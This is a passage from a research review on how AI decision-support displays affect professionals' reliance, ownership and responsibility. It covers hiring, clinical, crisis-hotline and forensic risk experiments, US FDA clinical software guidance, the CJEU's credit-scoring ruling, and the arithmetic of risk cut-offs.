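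People who built the analysis step by step asked the AI for a wider range of analysis than those who received it complete, and they found that the preparation took less effort. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread makes it unlikely that their sense of ownership was more than about 0.2 points higher, so directing the work does not seem to be enough to create ownership. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the AI writing much of what ended up on the sheet, even though participants could choose which questions to pursue.

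The experiment did not quite test judgment-first work, because nobody in the step-by-step group had to write an analysis before seeing the AI's. So it doesn't show whether writing one first would have protected their sense of ownership. The combined score could also have fallen entirely because people no longer saw the preparation as their own work or reasoning, even though they still felt answerable for it.

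Dropout makes the comparisons less certain. Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, 800 were left for the analysis, and the share who finished differed between versions by more than chance would explain. The groups may no longer be comparable if different kinds of people left each one. For example, if people who felt detached from the work were more likely to quit a particular version, its ownership score would look too high. The remaining participants did not differ detectably between versions in age, education or the other characteristics the researchers recorded. Dropout is less of a concern when comparing the completed and step-by-step versions, because their completion rates were almost identical. The chatbot group's completion rate was the highest and the furthest from the others.

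### Ownership in AI-assisted writing

Experiments on writing suggest that the order of work matters more when it determines who writes the text. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management wrote texts like those in their daily work. Compared with participants who wrote alone, those told to copy and paste the AI's response reported nearly 20% less ownership, while those who used AI to develop their own ideas reported about the same amount. Ma and colleagues describe this collaborative approach as drafting first and then asking the AI to refine the draft.

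That sequence resembles judgment-first work, but the groups differed in more than the order, since people who drafted first contributed ideas and sentences while the others contributed almost nothing. Copying also increased people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%, even though it reduced their feeling of ownership. The higher satisfaction in the hiring experiment is therefore poor evidence that people who chose first felt more ownership.

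Writing the first words oneself may not be enough to preserve full ownership either. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested an editor that suggested at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. The 176 participants still reported 0.85 to 1.0 points less ownership on a seven-point scale than when they wrote without AI. Some of this difference may be due to the type of text, since the unaided task was always an email and the assisted ones were a proposal and a cover letter.

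Half the participants in that study received suggestions that imitated their own writing style. Their felt ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of the other half, even though they used more of the AI's text.

These results about writing may not carry over to decisions. A recruiter choosing between six applicants is not the author of that choice in the way a writer is the author of a text, and can make the choice by listening to the applicants, regardless of how they were ranked. Deciding is more like writing when a professional signs a report whose reasons the AI wrote.

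### Whether professionals know how far advice moved them

A professional's sense of ownership may also depend on whether they notice the advice's influence. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how much 420 US primary care physicians said they were influenced with whether they changed their minds. Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), then rated on a five-point scale whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment.

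The physicians then read about an AI tool and saw its recommendation, which was randomly assigned to be for or against going ahead. They made a final yes-or-no decision and said whether they would have decided differently without the tool. In the table, "treat" covers both the prescription and the referral.

| First view | AI's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
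|---|---|---|---|
| Against treating | Treat | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Against treating | Do not treat | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| In favour of treating | Do not treat | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| In favour of treating | Treat | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Two-thirds of the physicians who were first against treating changed their decision after seeing advice to treat, but only about a quarter said the AI had made the difference. But among those who first favoured treating and then saw advice against it, slightly more reported an influence than changed their decision.

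The 40-point gap in the first row probably overstates how much influence the physicians failed to report. Among those who initially opposed treating and received AI advice not to treat, 18.2% still ended up treating, so some changes had other causes. One may be the switch from a five-point scale to a yes-or-no question, which forced unsure physicians to choose. Compared with advice not to treat, advice to treat raised the share of initially opposed physicians who ended up treating by about 48 percentage points. It raised the share who reported an influence by about 21 points, leaving a gap of nearly 28.

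This result also comes from a small group, because most physicians favoured treatment from the start. The odds and confidence intervals that Ryan and colleagues report imply that the group contained about 30 physicians, of whom 20 changed their decision and eight said they would have decided differently without AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Ryan and colleagues suggest that these physicians were either less aware of the AI's influence or less willing to admit it. They point to liability as a possible reason, since a physician may feel exposed when declining an action that a tool has explicitly recommended, and may then want to present the changed decision as their own. The question also asked physicians to imagine a decision they never made, and some may sincerely have believed that they would have decided to treat after more thought.

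A physician who believes this will probably feel that the decision was their own, however much the advice contributed. High ownership scores are therefore weak evidence that a professional reasoned independently. Ryan and colleagues did not measure ownership, however. All their physicians also gave a first view before seeing the advice, so the study cannot show whether the order of work affects how well people recognise the advice's influence. Professionals who judge first at least have an initial answer to check their memory against.

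### Interpreting the null result for responsibility

The hiring experiment found no reliable difference in felt responsibility, partly because its sample was small. Its planned test compared people who saw the ranking first with everyone else, including those who never saw one. Comparing them only with people who chose before seeing the ranking gives a slightly larger difference. Averaged over the three rounds, people who chose first scored about 0.17 points higher on the seven-point scale. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 points lower to 0.51 points higher, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. A study would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.17 points.

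If most people already agree strongly that they are responsible, a better display also can't raise their scores much. But this ceiling would hide increases much more than decreases, and Langer and colleagues had predicted a decrease among people who saw the ranking first. In the negotiation experiment, ownership averaged 5.91 without AI, higher than any responsibility score in the hiring experiment, and the researchers still detected a fall. They had far more participants and used a different measure, but their result shows that a decrease can be detected even when scores start high.

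Another explanation, from Langer and colleagues, is that people know they cannot transfer responsibility to an automated system. Someone playing a hiring manager may read "I feel responsible" as being about a hiring manager's duties and agree regardless of what the screen showed. Working professionals may hold this view even more firmly; one physician told Mansi and colleagues that a prescription was "still 100% on me". If so, a larger study of professionals could find the same high scores in both orders even if one order led them to do less of the reasoning themselves. Asking separately whose reasoning a decision reflects would be more likely to detect that difference.

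The hiring task also gave participants little reason to feel less responsible. The ranking was never wrong, and by the last two rounds at least 93% of people in every group, including the one with no ranking, chose one of the best applicants. Nobody had to answer for a bad hire. A recruiter who follows a ranking and hires someone unsuitable might well feel differently about who made the choice.

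## Calling the output information, a recommendation or a decision

A display can present the same result as a fact about the case, advice on what to do or a decision already made. A recruiter who reads "strong sales experience" still has to choose an applicant, while one who reads "hire this applicant" only has to agree. The wording may affect how closely professionals follow a program and how much of the decision remains theirs.

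Suppose a crisis hotline receives a call about a man in a mental health emergency, and a worker has to send either medical help or the police. A program has analysed a summary of the call.

| Form of the output | Message on the screen | What remains for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Signs of violence risk" | Judge how great the risk is and choose a response |
| Assessment | "High risk of violence" | Judge whether the estimate fits this man and whether it justifies sending the police |
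| Recommendation | "Call the police" | Accept the advice or find reasons against it |
| Default awaiting approval | "Police request ready. Approve or change." | Check the request, then approve or replace it |
| Reversible decision | "Police on their way. Cancel?" | Notice a mistake in time to stop it |

Each step down the table leaves the worker less to do. After a flag, the worker still has to ask how likely violence is and whether that likelihood justifies sending the police, who may endanger a harmless man. An assessment answers the first question, and a recommendation answers both. But a recommendation also gives the worker less information about the man. "Call the police" could mean that the program rates violence as almost certain, or as unlikely but too dangerous to ignore.

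One way to tell whether a change affects authority or only wording is to ask what happens if the worker does nothing. If the program has only produced a flag, an assessment, a recommendation or an unapproved request, nobody goes to the man's address. If it has already sent the police, they arrive unless the worker intervenes. Renaming the recommendation "AI decision" would change only the wording, as long as the worker still had to decide. Adding a timer that sends the prepared request after 30 seconds would shift authority to the program, even if the message stayed the same.

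### Flags and recommendations in emergency calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared flags with recommendations in a task much like the hotline example. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and, for each one, chose between medical help and the police. They told participants to call the police only if they believed the man described might turn violent.

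Each summary described the man as white or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. The researchers assigned these details at random, so the man's identity in the same emergency varied between participants. One group decided without AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike.

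Some participants saw advice worded as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the same cases, others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation group saw a message recommending it and the flag group saw no flag.

Clinicians and lay people called the police significantly more often for African-American and Muslim men when the biased model gave recommendations. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The lay participants' odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. None of these differences was statistically significant without AI or when the same biased model gave flags instead.

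Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Lay people, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Lay people, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

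If clinicians called the police in 25% of cases when the biased model recommended medical help, an odds ratio of 2.82 would mean that they called the police in about 48% of similar cases when it recommended doing so. Clinical training did not clearly protect against biased recommendations.

The table gives good evidence that wording affects reliance. Clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations far more than its flags, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that flags prevented discrimination is weaker. Clinicians' ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, and a rough comparison of the confidence intervals suggests that a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The gap for Muslim men, 1.49 with recommendations and 0.79 with flags, is harder to attribute to chance.

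Flags also had a drawback, because lay people made no detectable use of them even when the model was unbiased. Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model's flags because it called for the police unreasonably often. If so, flags helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is at the edge of what chance could explain. The analysis also tracked how often people called the police rather than whether they should have, so it cannot show whether flags improved decisions overall. The experiment did not measure ownership.

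### Information with and without a recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, the study of medical emergencies described earlier, tested whether adding a recommendation to descriptive information helps. Its 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians, and one nurse practitioner, from six US hospital systems. Each worked through 12 recorded cases based on injured children treated at one hospital.

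In three cases, the participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the patient's vital signs and injuries as they were reported in the recording, and marked abnormal values and changes over time. In the remaining six, the display also showed, at the end of the recording, a risk prediction and recommendations on blood transfusion and neurosurgery. The AI was simulated, and a quarter of its recommendations were deliberately wrong.

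| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information plus recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information plus recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Decisions were correct more often when the AI gave both information and a recommendation than when there was no AI, and they took no longer. But the direct comparison with information alone was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation itself helped.

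The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Clinicians often answered before any recommendation appeared. The final answers they chose while the recording was still playing were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the information-only cases, although the displays had offered the same kind of help up to that point. Part of this gap arises because clinicians who corrected an early answer after seeing the recommendation no longer counted in the early group. But only 16 of 408 answers changed from wrong to right in that way, so chance or some other difference between the cases probably contributed.

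Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians gave 34 wrong answers after a wrong recommendation appeared on the screen, but they had chosen 26 of those answers before it appeared. Only two answers changed from right to wrong.

The participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations at all. An emergency physician found even a wrong one useful, because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see advice that differed from the decision already made. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance and others because they did not know how the system had been trained.

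Several participants worried about their freedom to ignore the AI's recommendation, fearing that departing from it could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI as a junior doctor, assuming its training reflected the best standard of care. Another resident thought that ignoring it would be hard but possible, since physicians already set aside test results that do not fit their clinical judgment. These comments concern freedom to disagree, and the study did not have participants rate how much the decisions felt like their own.

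Removing the recommendation does not necessarily remove the pressure, because professionals may still look for an instruction in the assessment. The researchers interviewed nine emergency physicians while designing the displays, and some found a risk level hard to interpret without advice. One said that "medium risk" would have left them wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Which form works better may depend on how accurate the program is. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 lay people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants first gave their own answer. Some then saw the AI's recommended category with the words that supported it, while others saw evidence for and against every category, with two likely ones highlighted. In a pilot study, people were right about 80% of the time. When the AI was right 90% of the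 time, participants who saw a recommendation gave more correct final answers than those who saw only the analysis. When the AI was right 65% of the time, recommendations led to more overreliance and somewhat lower final accuracy, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The participants had no professional stake in the answers, but the pattern matches the one for the order of work, where following a program more often helps only if the program is better than the person.

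### The missing test of labels alone

None of the studies reviewed here changed only what the output was called. The emergency-call experiment comes closest, because its instructions left one obvious response to a man who might be violent. But the recommendation specified an action while the flag only indicated a risk, and only the recommendation group saw an explicit message in favour of medical help. The trauma experiment added a risk prediction along with the recommendation, and the news experiment changed the amount of evidence on the screen.

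To test the label's effect, researchers could vary only the label and keep the case, the program's output and the professional's authority the same. Every participant might see "Police response: yes" under the heading "Information", "Recommendation" or "Decision", and would still have to place the call. Researchers could then compare reliance and dissent, and ask participants whether the decision reflected their own reasoning. The existing studies don't show whether the word "recommendation" affects professionals or only the content that usually comes with it. They also don't show whether either one changes professionals' sense of ownership.

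### The value judgments in a recommendation

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) makes a philosophical argument that recommendations threaten ownership, whatever professionals feel. Zeiser separates three questions about responsibility: who is to blame, who can justify the decision, and whose decision it was. Zeiser calls the last one attributability. The answers may be different people. For example, a manager can take the blame for a decision an employee made.

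On this view, a decision belongs to a person when it expresses their value judgments. Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse workforce, sometimes prioritizes team spirit or specialist skills, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads every application herself, her choice reflects those values. If she follows a program's recommendation, her choice also reflects how the program weighs experience against education and other qualities. Susan may not know those weights, let alone agree with them. The decision is then less hers, because values she has not endorsed have significantly influenced it.

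This argument holds even if the program describes every applicant accurately and recommends someone who turns out to be excellent. It is also not enough for Susan's priorities to match the program's by coincidence, because she has to know what the program favours before she can endorse it.

Zeiser discusses a program that predicts which treatment other physicians would choose for a patient with breast cancer, based on those physicians' past decisions. A physician who follows the prediction adopts whatever balance they struck between benefits and side effects, without learning what it was.

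One objection is that professionals borrow other people's values all the time. A physician who follows a national guideline accepts its authors' view of which risks are worth taking, and few people would deny that the prescription is the physician's own. Susan also chooses on behalf of a company, which may prefer its own priorities to hers. Zeiser accepts that some borrowing is unavoidable, treats attributability as a matter of degree, and leaves open which decisions need to express the professional's own values. Against machine learning, Zeiser argues that designers make many value judgments during development, often by intuition, and that users have little chance of discovering them. This argument applies more strongly to an unexplained ranking than to a program that follows a published guideline.

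Attributability also differs from the ownership that questionnaires measure, because it depends on where the values in a decision came from, which a professional may not know. Susan could feel that a hire was entirely her own when it was not attributable to her in Zeiser's sense. A hire could also be attributable to her, if she understands and shares the program's priorities, even though she feels that the program made the choice for her.

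### Whether descriptions leave the values to the professional

Susan could regain ownership by learning the program's priorities and endorsing them, or by setting them herself. Alternatively, the program could describe the case and leave the choice of action to the professional. If a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the physician still has to decide whether removing it, monitoring it or leaving it alone is best for the patient.

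Zeiser's reply to this remedy is that descriptions carry value judgments as well. Designers decide what the program should detect, which data to train it on and what standard of fairness it should meet. They also decide how much evidence justifies a warning. Suppose the designers of the hotline program consider a missed case of violence four times as bad as a false flag. The program should then flag any man whose estimated risk is above 20%:

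1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20

If the designers consider a false alarm as bad as missed violence, the threshold for a flag is 50%. A man with an estimated risk of 30% is then not flagged, but he would be if they considered missed violence four times as bad. A worker who sees only the flag can't tell how the designers weighed the two errors. Showing the 30% estimate would leave that judgment to the worker, but the designers would still have decided what counts as violence.

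The emergency-call experiment partly supports the descriptive remedy. The biased model produced both the flags and the recommendations, so the flags were as biased as the advice. But participants did not follow the bias when they were shown flags instead of recommendations.

That may not happen when a description seems neutral. In the trauma study, participants had fewer worries about the information display than about the recommendations, and one expected it to be "pretty objective". A few pointed out, though, that it could stress the wrong finding or leave out something important. The researchers suspect that people examine such summaries less critically than recommendations. If so, descriptive output could influence what professionals notice while they still feel free to choose.

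Professionals also decide for themselves how to treat the output. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for or diagnose melanoma. Some saw AI as one tool among many, some as a check on a decision they had already made, some as a second opinion when they were undecided, and some as an expert guide for less experienced colleagues. One clinician could therefore treat the words "suspicious lesion" as a piece of evidence, while another could treat them as close to an instruction.

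### Support and direction in US medical software rules

Regulators and courts also have to distinguish a program that informs a decision from one that effectively makes it. In the United States, the distinction helps determine whether software for health professionals is a medical device and therefore subject to oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's final guidance on the subject, describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding. It dates from 6 January 2026, and a version with a minor correction replaced it on 29 January.

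The law excludes software from the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline, and it must be intended to support professionals or give them recommendations. Finally, it must let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

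The FDA interprets support to mean that software may inform or influence a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. A list of treatment options counts as support, even in order of priority, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. This differs from Zeiser's distinction between description and recommendation. A ranked list of drugs is a recommendation, yet it still counts as support. A sepsis alarm describes the patient's condition, but the FDA treats it as a specific diagnostic output and regulates the software as a device.

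Under the revised guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate, provided it meets all the other criteria. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one selected answer instead of a list, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this made it hard for developers to follow good clinical practice when there was only one appropriate option.

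This is a decision not to enforce the rules, rather than a finding that a single recommendation counts as support. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can reverse that decision later. The agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate, according to the National Law Review.

The FDA's examples show that wording alone does not determine how the agency treats software. Software may recommend a specific antibiotic for a physician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it remains under FDA oversight if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The new tolerance can extend to software that predicts the future risk of a heart attack or similar event from routine information, but not to software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

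Professionals need time to review a program's advice independently. The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. But it does not accept that professionals can review this material properly during a critical, time-sensitive task. A program that recommends blood transfusions during emergency treatment would therefore remain a device, even if the screen called its output "information for consideration". The criterion concerns whether the software is intended to make independent review possible, so meeting it does not prove that busy physicians carry out the review.

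### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked instead at what people do with a program's output. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that the companies receiving its scores made the decisions.

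The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A score might seem to fall outside Article 22 because it is only a probability and a bank still has to respond to the loan application.

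The CJEU rejected that reading. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score, and SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant. Producing such a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

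The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally could not explain it. Under the ruling, the law prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards, including at least the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA.

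The CJEU interpreted Article 22 again on 27 February 2025, in a case that *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

Under the CJEU's 2023 ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how strongly the recipient relies on it, and the court set no percentage. The ruling concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it did not settle how Article 22 applies to a hospital that calculates risks for its own physicians. Recruitment is probably the closest parallel among the professions discussed here. If an outside company grades job applicants and an employer rejects nearly everyone with a low grade, calling the grade "information" may not keep it outside Article 22.

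## Numeric probabilities and risk categories

A program that produces a credit score or a violence assessment usually starts by combining facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into an estimated probability that something will happen within a set period. It can then show that number, or compare it with fixed cut-offs and show a category such as "high risk", or a colour.

Suppose a program estimates the chance that a psychiatric patient will be violent in the year after discharge, and labels everyone at 30% or above "high risk". A psychiatrist who sees only the label can't tell a patient at 31% from one at 85%. Patients at 29% and 31% also get different labels, though their estimates differ by only two percentage points.

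Small differences in what the professional enters can also change a patient's risk category. In *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations* (Chiang, Glance and colleagues, 2015), trained actors presented the same medical histories to 15 Australian general practitioners (GPs), who entered the symptoms into a cancer risk calculator. For one history, the estimated risk of ovarian cancer ranged from 3.2% to 33.3% because the GPs interpreted the symptoms differently. Some recorded bloating as abdominal swelling and others as abdominal pain. With a 30% cut-off for "high risk", the same woman's category would depend on which GP entered her symptoms.

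Categories still have practical advantages, but low, medium and high bands can obscure differences in risk and reduce precision. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* makes both points in presenting FoVOx2, a revised tool for predicting violence.

### Who sets the cut-off

Cut-offs can come from national guidance, software settings or researchers' proposals. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets a 3% risk of cancer as the threshold for urgent referral. *Risk prediction tools for cancer in primary care* (Usher-Smith, Emery and colleagues, 2015) describes software that prompts GPs when a patient's risk reaches 2%, a threshold that users can adjust. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes new bands for an existing scale that predicts aggression on hospital wards.

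The professional can also choose the category. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* describes a form on which clinicians score a young patient on several items, then decide for themselves whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. These labels resemble the ones a program displays, but they record the clinician's conclusion.

When a court makes the decision, the judge might set the threshold. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003) reports a survey in which 26 judges said how likely violence should be before a court commits someone to hospital for a short time as a danger to others. They chose among five risk classes from an earlier study of psychiatric patients. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the class with a 26% chance of violence.

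### The costs behind a cut-off

As in the hotline example, a cut-off depends on how bad its designers consider each kind of mistake. In the discharge example, a false alarm keeps in hospital a patient who would not have been violent, and a miss releases one who would have been. Let *F* be the harm done by a false alarm, *M* the harm done by a miss, and *p* the patient's chance of violence.

If the psychiatrist keeps the patient in hospital, the decision is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the psychiatrist discharges the patient, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Keeping the patient is the better choice when

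*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If needless confinement counts as 3 units of harm and missed violence as 7, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 7) = 30%.

Anyone who acts at a given cut-off is behaving as if a miss were a certain number of times as bad as a false alarm, and the formula can also be used to calculate that number.

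| Cut-off | Source | Harm of a miss, if a false alarm counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Software prompt for GPs | 49 |
| 3% | NICE threshold for urgent cancer referral | about 32 |
| 26% | The judges' group choice for short-term commitment | about 2.8 |
| 30% | The discharge example | about 2.3 |

These ratios are arithmetic. The people who set the cut-offs may never have considered them and may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of specialist appointments. The formula also assumes that the estimates are accurate and that keeping a patient in hospital prevents the violence.

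The right threshold depends on the action as well as the outcome. Phoning a discharged patient every week does little harm if the patient turns out to be safe, so it could be worth doing at a 2% risk. Confinement takes away the patient's freedom, so it needs a much higher threshold. A risk label designed for decisions about confinement is therefore a poor guide to who should get a phone call. A professional who is given the probability can apply a different threshold to each action.

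People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, which uses this kind of calculation to derive thresholds for involuntary hospitalisation, reports two pilot studies of attitudes to the two errors. Most participants preferred three days in hospital to being attacked by someone with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. The people harmed by these errors rarely set the cut-off. *Risky Business* points out that a mistaken "high risk" prediction can restrict a person's rights and add to the stigma they face.

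### Professionals' own thresholds

When the display shows only a number, the professional has to decide how high a risk warrants action. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPs' own values influence their decisions in that situation. They gave 200 UK GPs nine descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer each patient urgently and whether the risk was negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw a program's numeric estimate of the risk and could revise both ratings.

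Afterwards, the GPs answered general questions about the benefits and harms of referral and about how bad it is to miss a cancer or refer someone unnecessarily. GPs who saw more benefit to patients were more likely to refer, and this was the strongest predictor. Those who considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral were also more likely to refer, and a 50-point difference in how much worse they rated a miss went with a difference of about 0.2 points on the five-point referral scale. The program's estimate did not detectably weaken the influence of these values.

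Kostopoulou and colleagues think GPs reduce a number to its general meaning, such as "this risk is high", and apply a simple principle like "better safe than sorry", rather than calculating the pros and cons for each patient. The resulting threshold for referral seems fairly stable. In the team's earlier research, 165 GPs judged possible cases of two cancers about a year apart. Those who readily referred patients for one cancer tended to do so for the other, but skill at telling who needed a referral for one did not predict skill for the other.

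In Zeiser's sense, a GP owns a referral more when it reflects the GP's own view of the two errors than when it follows a "high risk" label whose threshold the GP has not endorsed. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not ask GPs whether the decisions felt like their own, so applying the results to ownership is an inference.

But if each professional sets their own threshold, two patients with the same symptoms and the same estimated risk may get different treatment because one has a more cautious doctor. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite evidence that differences in practices' referral thresholds account for more missed cancers than differences in their ability to recognise who needs a referral. The judges' varied answers suggest that a person's liberty could similarly depend on which judge hears the case. A common cut-off would make these decisions more consistent, even if it reduced the professional's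 part in them.

### Words and numbers in forensic experiments

Much of the research on how professionals respond to risk formats comes from forensic psychiatry and psychology, where assessors advise courts and hospitals on who may be violent. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) asked 60 experienced forensic clinicians to make hypothetical decisions about two people, one at relatively high risk and the other relatively low. They varied how much case history the clinicians saw and whether it came with a summary statement of risk. When the summary gave a probability, clinicians distinguished best between the two people, placing the riskier one under greater security. Without that information, they tended to be cautious or even declined to decide.

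In a later experiment, *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant. The clinicians' verbal estimates for one group of violent offenders also shifted when they compared it with another group. Adding verbal terms to a numeric probability had no detectable effect on their hypothetical decisions, though a study this small could miss a modest effect. The disagreement undermines one argument for categories, because two assessors can accept the same label and have very different risks in mind. A published cut-off would remove some of that ambiguity.

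Numbers have a similar problem when clinicians produce them. In Slovic and Monahan's *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), 137 forensic clinicians read eight short descriptions of psychiatric patients. They estimated the chance that each patient would harm someone within three years, judged whether the patient was dangerous, and decided whether to force treatment on a patient who refused it. About half the clinicians used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with many small values, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, and a top option of "greater than 40%".

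| | Scale in steps of ten | Scale with small values |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Patients judged to need forced treatment | 35% | 35% |
| Patients judged dangerous among those estimated at 20% | 2% | 53% |

The scale halved the estimates but did not change the judgments of danger. Both groups also ranked the patients in almost the same order. Slovic and Monahan conclude that the clinicians used the scale to rank patients, and that the figures had little fixed meaning. For one patient, the average estimate was 52% on one scale and 27% on the other, so a 30% cut-off would have labelled that patient differently depending on the scale.

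Here the yes-or-no category was more stable than the number. Slovic and Monahan nevertheless advise against going back to simply stating that someone is dangerous, because a decision-maker needs to know how likely violence is. They argue for probabilities based on statistical studies of similar patients, which risk tools provide. A tool's estimate does not depend on the clinician's response scale, but clinicians who have no fixed idea of what 20% means may also misread that figure on the screen.

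### The same risk as a percentage and a frequency

The wording of a number can affect decisions as much as the choice between a number and a label. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists reacted to percentages and to frequencies. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports that in one comparison, 41% of clinicians refused to discharge a patient, Mr Jones, when they read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to him would commit a violent act, but 21% refused when they read that patients similar to him had a 20% chance of doing so.

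The two statements mean the same thing, but in follow-up studies the percentage led people to imagine one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequency produced frightening images of violent patients. By the threshold formula, a clinician who refuses discharge at 20% is treating missed violence as at least four times as bad as needless confinement. About twice as many clinicians acted as if they held that view when they read the frequency as when they read the percentage. The designer's choice of wording can therefore influence the level of risk at which professionals act, even when the display has no cut-off.

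The effect doesn't seem to apply to all professionals. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions of the violence made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

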